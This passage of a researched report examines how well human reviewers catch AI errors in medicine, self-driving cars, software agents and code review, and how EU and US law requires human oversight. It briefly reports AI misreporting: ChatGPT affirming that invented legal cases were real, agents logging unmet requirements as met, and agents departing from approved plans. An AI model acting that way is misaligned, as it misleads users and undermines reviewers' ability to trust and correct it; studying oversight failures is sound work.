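The doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of that gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. For comparison, planted errors lowered the average score by about 12 points in the similar trial by Qazi and colleagues.

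This is encouraging, but the trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so we can't tell which one worked. The traffic light is also in effect a second opinion from three other AI systems, so it can warn a doctor only about errors those systems detect, and language models often make the same mistakes. A green light beside a wrong recommendation could make the doctor less likely to question it. Planted errors may also be easier for another model to detect than errors a model makes by itself. A hospital would need to test the light on its own system's real errors.

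### Choosing and training reviewers

Some people are much better at a checking task than others. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study of face recognition, in which software proposes a match and a person is supposed to confirm it. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of how well they tell faces apart. Those who scored highest agreed most with the software about how similar faces were. David Dobolyi, who led the study, concludes that organisations need to measure how good their reviewers are, just as they would with an AI model.

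That advice is sound, but agreeing with the software isn't the same as catching its mistakes, since a reviewer who always agreed would catch none. The study supports testing reviewers for ability, but it doesn't show whether the best face recognisers also catch the most false matches.

Ranking reviewers by catch rate is slow. An organisation would need to plant about 80 errors per reviewer to have an 80% chance of telling one who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 60%. At one a week for each reviewer, that would take a year and a half. A test session full of errors would be quicker, but it would overstate the share of errors each reviewer catches in normal work, where errors are rare. It could still show who is better, if the reviewers who do best in the session also do best when errors are rare.

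Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training on it, yet wrong recommendations still misled many of them. Practice at the task itself looks more promising. The fact-checkers' unaided accuracy rose by more than seven points, though some of that could be due to weaker participants dropping out. In the skin study, experienced doctors also resisted wrong advice better than medical students did.

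### Time, workload and authority

Even a good reviewer needs time. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read a 600-word note, and more to check it. If the median approval takes 20 seconds, reviewers are approving most of the notes without reading them in full. Reviewers also do worse when they are doing several things at once. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that mental workload increases automation bias.

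Reviewers also need to be able to act on what they find. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who write that clinicians need four things for their judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene.

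The last two factors are easy to overlook because they don't affect what a reviewer notices. Suppose a nurse notices 70% of an AI's wrong alerts but has to phone a senior doctor to cancel one, and does so only half the time. Only 35% of the wrong alerts are then cancelled. More training in spotting errors could raise that to 50% at most, while letting the nurse cancel alerts directly could raise it to 70%. The nurse might also cancel more correct alerts that way, so the hospital would have to count those as well.

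### Losing the skill

Reviewers may get worse at a task if an AI does most of it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of patients examined without it in the three months afterwards.

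The study doesn't establish that AI caused the six-point drop, because it compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed between the periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. If AI did cause the drop, it would be alarming, because the 19 doctors were experienced and it took only three months.

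The detection rate with AI supports that objection. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Loss of skill alone wouldn't easily explain why doctors did worse with AI than they had before it was introduced. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain both falls. The study is therefore a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

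Regular work without AI is the obvious precaution against reviewers losing their skills, and it produces the data needed to detect a decline. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging a case before seeing the AI's output may also help doctors keep their skills, though diagnosis takes longer. Their trial was too short to test the effect on skills.

### Conditions for competent review

Most of these causes leave traces that an organisation can measure. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists conditions under which a person can usefully check AI systems that write, defend and test software, with an indicator for each. Most of them would suit other kinds of review:

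| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can do the task unaided | Unaided catch rate on planted faults, measured periodically |
| There is enough time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| The reviewer has the evidence and knows how uncertain the AI is | Decision records with missing information |
| The reviewer judges before seeing the AI's answer | Share of decisions with an earlier judgement on record; how often the two disagree |
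| The reviewer stays alert | Catch rate on planted faults over time; override rate compared with the AI's error rate |
| The reviewer is independent of the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| The reviewer can stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Ghanem's seven conditions are a proposal, and nobody has tested whether organisations that meet all of them catch more errors. The heart-sounds trial is a reason to doubt that the fourth condition is enough by itself. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors unaided is also not enough, because people who can find an error alone may accept it when an AI presents it as correct. Planting some errors in the AI's output, shown with its usual explanation and confidence, would measure how often reviewers catch errors when working with the AI.

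The override rate is the easiest indicator to collect, since most software already records when a reviewer changes an output. A low rate can prove that review is failing. If audits show that an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer changes only 1% of its outputs, that reviewer is correcting at most a fifth of the errors. A reviewer who changes 5% might be correcting all of them or changing only outputs that were right, so proving that review works also requires checking which outputs the reviewer changed.

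## Supervising vehicles and software agents while they act

The person in the driver's seat of a self-driving test car may have two seconds between the car's mistake and a crash, so they can't review the mistake the way a doctor can reread an AI-drafted note. To prevent the crash, they have to notice the danger, realise that the car won't deal with it, and act, often after weeks in which the car made no serious mistake.

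Software agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions, such as browsing websites or editing code. Their mistakes usually do harm more slowly than a vehicle's, so a person can often check the work afterwards. But by then it may be too late to undo a payment or restore a deleted file.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a test car is travelling at 40 mph towards a pedestrian while its supervisor is looking at the dashboard. With plausible but invented times, a takeover goes like this:

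| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Look up and find the pedestrian | 1.0 s | 18 m |
| Realise that the car isn't going to stop | 1.0 s | 18 m |
| Move a foot to the brake | 0.5 s | 9 m |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2.6 s | 23 m |
| Total | 5.1 s | 68 m |

The car covers two-thirds of the distance before anyone touches the brake. At a steady 40 mph, it would cover all 68 metres in 3.8 seconds, so a supervisor needs at least that much warning to avoid a collision. One who is already watching the pedestrian skips the first step and needs 2.8 seconds.

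The second step is unique to supervision. A driver who sees a pedestrian in the road brakes, but a supervisor has reason to wait, because the car has probably detected the pedestrian too and will probably stop by itself.

In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers who had no reason to hurry took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. Attention also fades during long periods of monitoring. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a dial for rare, irregular jumps of its pointer, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour.

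### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the operator was about 19 minutes into the drive. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account.

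Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, Smart Cities Dive and the newsletter article *Blind Spot* summarise the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---:|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detected Herzberg but didn't identify her as a pedestrian |
| 1.5 s | It planned to steer around her, treating her as stationary |
| 1.2 s | It determined that a collision was imminent |
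| 0.2 s | It alerted the operator |

The system kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each change reset its record of her movement, so it never predicted her path. Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, which left emergency stops to the operator. She was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

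The alert came when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg, too late for anyone to stop it. Only an operator who was already watching the road could have prevented the crash. A warning 5.6 seconds before impact might have given even a distracted operator enough time, but if the system sounded an alarm for every object it couldn't identify, so many would be false that operators would learn to ignore them.

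The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and doing too little about their complacency. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. A second person might have noticed that the operator wasn't watching the road.

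Improving the software might have helped more. Uber told investigators that its revised system would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

### What Waymo's test drivers prevented

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) estimated how often safety drivers succeed, which a single crash can't show. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, nearly all of them in 2019 with a trained operator on board. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operator hadn't.

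The analysis counts 47 contacts with other road users, 18 actual and 29 simulated. In two of the 29, the car did hit something, but less hard than in the simulation, so the operators prevented 27 contacts, or 57%. Counting all 29 as prevented would give 62%. "Crash" is too strong a word for some of the contacts, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

The operators' success depended heavily on the type of collision. They prevented or softened 14 of 15 angled collisions, such as when another driver failed to give way, but only 2 of 16 rear-end collisions. In nearly all of the rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can do little about.

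Operators had to prevent contact only 29 times in 6.1 million miles, or about once every 210,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, an operator who drove 2,000 hours a year would have to do so about once every four years. Operators took over far more often than that, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety, and in more than 99.9% of cases there would have been no contact even if they hadn't.

The estimate relies on Waymo's own models of how other people would have reacted, which predicted a single reaction in each case. It is also based on trained employees and 2019 software. Car owners supervising a driver-assistance system may do much worse.

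### What remote staff control

Waymo's driverless taxis have no operator on board, but the company employs remote staff to assist them. When the software can't determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, the car sends a question and its camera views to a worker, who can answer or suggest a path. The staff don't drive the cars remotely. Waymo has said since 2024 that the software remains in control throughout and doesn't have to follow the suggestion.

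Remote staff are therefore a poor defence against sudden danger. If a child runs into the road, the car has to brake before anyone in an office could understand the scene. Remote staff also can't correct a mistake the car makes confidently, because the car won't send them a question about it.

Even when the system requests help, the person's answer may be wrong. In the Austin school bus incident, the car had stopped correctly, and the remote worker then gave it a wrong answer.

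The number of questions can also rise suddenly. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. The company later said that a spike in these requests had caused a backlog, and that the delays had added to congestion. Suppose one worker serves 40 cars and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. If each car sends one question per hour, the worker is busy for 20 minutes of that hour. If each sends four, each hour brings 80 minutes of work, and cars have to queue for answers.

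### Approving an agent's steps or its plan

A person can supervise a software agent by approving each step, reading a log of its actions, or checking the finished result. Approving each step can prevent harm, but if an agent takes 200 steps and each needs 10 seconds of thought, approval takes more than half an hour. Frequent approval requests also encourage people to approve steps without thinking. In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), one developer said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

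One remedy is for the agent to ask for approval only before actions that can't be undone, such as a payment. The person then sees few requests, but each may depend on earlier steps that nobody checked. A request to pay for museum tickets can look sensible even if the agent chose the wrong day.

Many coding agents also let the user approve a plan before they start. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Some expected to inspect the code later instead. This can be reasonable, but one of them said that reading a skipped section of the plan would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

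Felder and colleagues then built a display that separates a plan into assumptions, decisions and tests that the code must pass. Sixteen developers who tried it felt more in control than with the usual plans, but took longer to review each plan. Approving a good plan also doesn't guarantee the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite a study of nearly 17,000 agent runs in which agents often departed from the plans they were given.

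### Reading an agent's log

A log lets people check what the agent did, if they can find the mistake in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser on a person's behalf and records its actions with explanations and screenshots.

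In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study tested shorter summaries. People recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

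For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four answers with the original log and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published averages:

| | Original log | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
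| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they caught exactly as many as before. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two fewer right answers, which could easily be chance. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new display. One possible reason is that the display showed a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if that was false, so the tick added no independent evidence.

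These studies were small, and participants could use the web to redo the task themselves. They might not do this in everyday use, and several said they wouldn't make the effort.

### Checking the finished code

Code is easier to check than a web search, because a person can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well people use this advantage. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the supplied tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

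That produced 71 usable cases with a silent defect, and people fixed 28 of them, or 39%. The table shows how far they got:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---:|
| The code had a silent defect | 71 |
| The person made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The check concerned a specific risk in the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
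| The person fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from less targeted checks, including reading and editing the code directly.

Almost no one accepted the agent's work without checking it. The most common reason people missed the defect, in 23 cases, was that they checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero. Testing with a cancelled charge, though sensible, would not have revealed it. In five cases, people produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

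People's confidence ratings would not have identified the failures, since they were 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. Time spent was a better sign. People averaged 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Keyboard activity was misleading because those who succeeded spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps reading or thinking.

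People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They checked about as often, but chose better checks. Visible failures may have a shorter effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after code with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people did the tasks with a correct one in between, so this is weak evidence that a single success is enough to make people relax.

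Success rates also varied by defect, from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall 39% is specific to these six defects. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

### One scientist and a team of agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes that arose on their own, unlike the deliberate defects in the previous study. One scientist directed several AI agents at a US X-ray facility for more than 50 hours over three sessions. A lead agent passed instructions to specialist agents that operated the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. Another AI system later used the transcripts to trace who had made each error and who had caught it.

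The scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in the three sessions. The audit counted only errors that somebody corrected, so these percentages would have been lower if it had included errors that nobody noticed. But agents caught many errors themselves, and the scientist might have found some of those later.

The agents had overlooked many of the errors that the scientist did catch. In the third session, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct, but the scientist saw on a plot that the points were still 0.05 mm apart. An agent then found the fault in the code. Agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. The percentages come from one scientist at one facility and may not apply elsewhere, but a person who looks at the physical results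 can clearly catch errors that a check of the settings misses.

### More code than people can review

Agents can also produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 code changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

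The company's volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Automated reviews covered 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%.

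Despite this, the share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise. This is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, since developers would have had to undo a lot of broken code. It is much weaker evidence that the code contained no more defects than before.

A reversion requires somebody to notice a fault and decide to remove the whole change. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them have a defect, and staff notice and revert 20 of those. The reversion rate is 2%. If the company later makes 2,000 changes a month, 200 have a defect and staff revert 40 of those, the reversion rate is still 2%. But the defect rate has risen from 5% to 10%, and the number of defective changes left in the product each month has risen from 30 to 160.

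Developers also repair many faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised each developer's number of bug fixes to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired new AI-written code or old faults that developers now had time to fix. Developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. But reversion rates and early fixes don't reveal security holes that nobody has found yet, or code that works today but will be hard to modify next year.

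### Approving more and commenting less

Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to AI-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on the code-sharing site GitHub during the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

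The agents were also improving in 2025, and the study didn't measure the quality of their code. If later code had fewer faults, a careful reviewer would also have approved more of it and found less to comment on. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed the wording of these reviewers' comments and found no decline in how specific or actionable they were. This suggests that reviewers who still commented hadn't become careless in what they wrote, but it can't show whether those who stayed silent had read the code.

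*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives another reason not to blame familiarity with AI alone. In a much larger set of code changes, people were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review AI-written ones, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Comments per 1,000 lines fell for human-written code too, as would happen if workloads were growing. A company would need to recheck a random sample of approved changes to find out whether reviewers are missing more defects or have fewer to find.

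## Laws that require a human reviewer

No law stopped the software company in the previous section from reducing the share of its code that people reviewed. For some decisions, such as refusing medical cover or cutting off a driver's income, the law requires a person to take part. Most of these laws specify the person's qualifications or powers, but very few require anyone to find out how many errors the person catches.

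### Oversight and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, and some that are part of medical devices. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

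Awareness is a weak defence, since wrong advice misled doctors who had just had 20 hours of training on the weaknesses of language models. The word "effectively" could justify a demand for stronger evidence, but the article doesn't define it or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the trade-off this creates for regulators between a checklist, which is cheap but may not show whether oversight works, and an experiment with real reviewers, which is expensive and may produce results that don't apply elsewhere.

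Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check may catch few extra mistakes, because the software's wrong matches tend to look like the person sought, and the same resemblance can fool both checkers. It can also lead to more correct matches being rejected, up to 20% if each checker wrongly rejects 10%.

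One of the two reviewers can be the person operating the system, according to the explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national law can also waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Wrong matches in these fields are among the most harmful because they can lead to arrest or deportation.

Article 15 sets no numerical accuracy rate. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* adds that the level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. A single number would make little sense for a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices. Yorke found a similar approach across 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services,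 which call for testing and oversight but leave many of the measures and pass marks to providers and public bodies. Yorke accepts that people who know the task may be best placed to choose these, but wants them to justify their choices.

The declared accuracy describes the system without its reviewers, so a buyer can't tell from the instructions how many errors will remain after review.

### When the duties start

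Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, give these dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
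| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell the same design for years without complying with either article, while a competitor that launches a month later must comply with both.

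### Token reviewers under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

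The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. Dutch courts had to decide whether Uber had done this when it closed four drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its software only raised the suspicion and specialist staff then investigated. According to the law firm De Clercq, the first court accepted that two employees had to agree on each closure, and called this "meaningful human intervention".

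The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* says this finding covered three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't shown how its staff influenced those decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. The fourth driver had been interviewed before losing the account, which was enough to make real human involvement plausible.

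An interview gives the reviewer information the software didn't have, though it doesn't show that the decision was right. Records could also have helped Uber. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there were no examples or figures for cases in which staff had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account.

The Dutch data protection authority also investigated Uber's deactivation of drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French authority, CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in the deactivations it treated as automated decisions, and that Uber was fined nearly €825 million.

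In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a credit score that the German agency SCHUFA had calculated and a lender had used. A poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, as the law firm TLT explains. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22.

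In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, as part of a wider package, so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

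### Refusals of medical cover

Some US states require a qualified person to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to refuse, delay or reduce care for that reason. Insurers there can still use AI to approve requests. This is sensible, because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal made on medical necessity grounds individually, using independent medical judgement.

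A doctor's signature doesn't guarantee a careful review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 15,000 hours if each refusal had taken three minutes. Cigna replied that the process only sped up routine checks of claims for care that patients had already received. Cigna's software matched tests with approved diagnoses and was much simpler than current AI, but a better system would give doctors even less reason to open the file.

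California's law also requires insurers to review their AI tools' performance periodically. It doesn't require them to test the doctors in the same way.

### Court filings with invented cases

Lawyers who sign court documents are responsible for the contents, whoever or whatever wrote them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and another had signed the brief without reading the cases. When the airline couldn't find the cases, the first lawyer asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. In June 2023 a New York federal judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate.

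One clear advantage of this arrangement is that the signer bears some of the consequences of an error. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes two minutes to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all costs $200, so a $5,000 fine alone makes checking worthwhile if an unchecked brief has more than a 4% chance of leading to one. The lawyer also risks losing clients or facing professional discipline.

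Fines haven't stopped people from filing AI-invented material in court. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such material. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions and was growing by several a day, so the total is now probably much higher. Many involve people representing themselves, who have less training and no licence to lose. The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and it leaves out invented cases that no one noticed.

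Some fabricated citations get past the judge as well. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial court order refusing a woman's request to reopen the case relied on two cases that don't exist. Her husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, a common practice in American courts, and the judge signed it. On appeal, the lawyer filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that AI had written the material but didn't establish this.

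Two people with legal training and a duty to check had signed documents containing the false citations. The woman's side pointed them out on appeal, just as the airline had pointed out the ones in *Mata*. An opponent has a strong incentive to look for errors and no reason to trust the document. Most AI output, such as a medical note, has no reader who is trying to prove it wrong.

### What the rules assume about people

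In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can notice an algorithm's mistakes and know when to overrule it. Research shows that people do both badly. Green also argued that these policies do harm by making faulty systems easier to adopt without making them safer, because a government agency can answer objections by promising that a person will make the final decision.

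The experiments described earlier support the first part of this argument, though catch rates vary too much to say that people can't do the job at all. The second part is harder to prove because it requires knowing which systems agencies would have abandoned without an oversight rule. The first Uber judgment is at least an example of how it can happen, because the court accepted the company's description of a two-person procedure as evidence of meaningful review.

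In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, protecting the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, investigators initially put much of the blame on the operators. But the operators had thought a valve was shut because of a control room light that indicated only that the signal to close it had been sent.

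The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she could have watched the road, but she had no control over Uber's decisions to disable the emergency braking and remove the second operator.

Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer depends on what they could realistically have done. The lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up each case in a minute or two. A doctor whose employer allows 20 seconds per note is in a very different position, even though the signature has the same legal meaning. Workloads can also jump suddenly. According to Naito, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. The office can hold its examiners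 responsible for each decision, but that doesn't give them more time to review the applications.

### Appeal, dignity and accountability

A common reply to Green is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. A person who loses a job or a benefit may be owed a hearing from someone who can understand their reasons, even if the hearing doesn't make decisions more accurate. A hearing also gives them someone to hold responsible. This is a good argument for real hearings, but it doesn't justify token ones. The three Uber drivers weren't heard, and complaining to a reviewer who can't change the outcome doesn't help them.

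Appeals can also be more accurate than routine review, because the affected person brings new information. A driver, for example, may be able to explain a detour that looks like fraud in the data. But few people appeal. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients in private Medicare plans appealed 11.7% of refused requests for prior approval in 2023, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed were probably right more often. But if even a tenth of these were wrong, appeals corrected only about half of all wrong refusals. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved.

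Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it. This is a demanding test, and most existing human procedures might fail it too. An agency should therefore also measure how often its staff are wrong without the algorithm, or it could reject a flawed system and keep a worse process.

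### A duty to have a reviewer and a duty to measure one

Suppose two insurers each use AI that proposes 10,000 refusals, of which 1,000 are wrong. At both, a doctor reviews every refusal and overturns no correct ones, but the doctors at the second insurer are much better at catching errors:

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong refusals overturned | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong refusals sent to patients | 900 | 300 |
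| Expected number in an audit of 300 refusals | 27 | 10 |

Both insurers comply with a rule that a doctor must review each refusal, even though the first wrongly refuses three times as many patients as the second. Independent doctors could probably detect this difference by auditing 300 refusals.

Governments already require this kind of measurement in other fields. Airport screeners under EU rules may have to retrain if they miss too many planted weapons, and American states audit a random sample of food-benefit cases and can lose money if their error rate is too high. This requirement is harder to impose on a clinic with one doctor, which might need years to plant enough errors for a reliable estimate. Organisations could also plant errors that are easy to find, so a regulator would want someone outside the organisation to choose them.

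For catching errors, a duty to measure is still the better rule, because it exposes a reviewer who approves everything. It can't replace the right to a hearing, because a good average doesn't help someone whose own case was decided wrongly. The AI Act allows both. White & Case notes that many of the technical standards and guidelines for high-risk systems are still being developed, and the amended Act requires the Commission's guidelines to cover Article 14. Before the duties start in December 2027, the Commission could recommend that providers and users test oversight with planted errors and report the share that reviewers catch alongside the system's accuracy.
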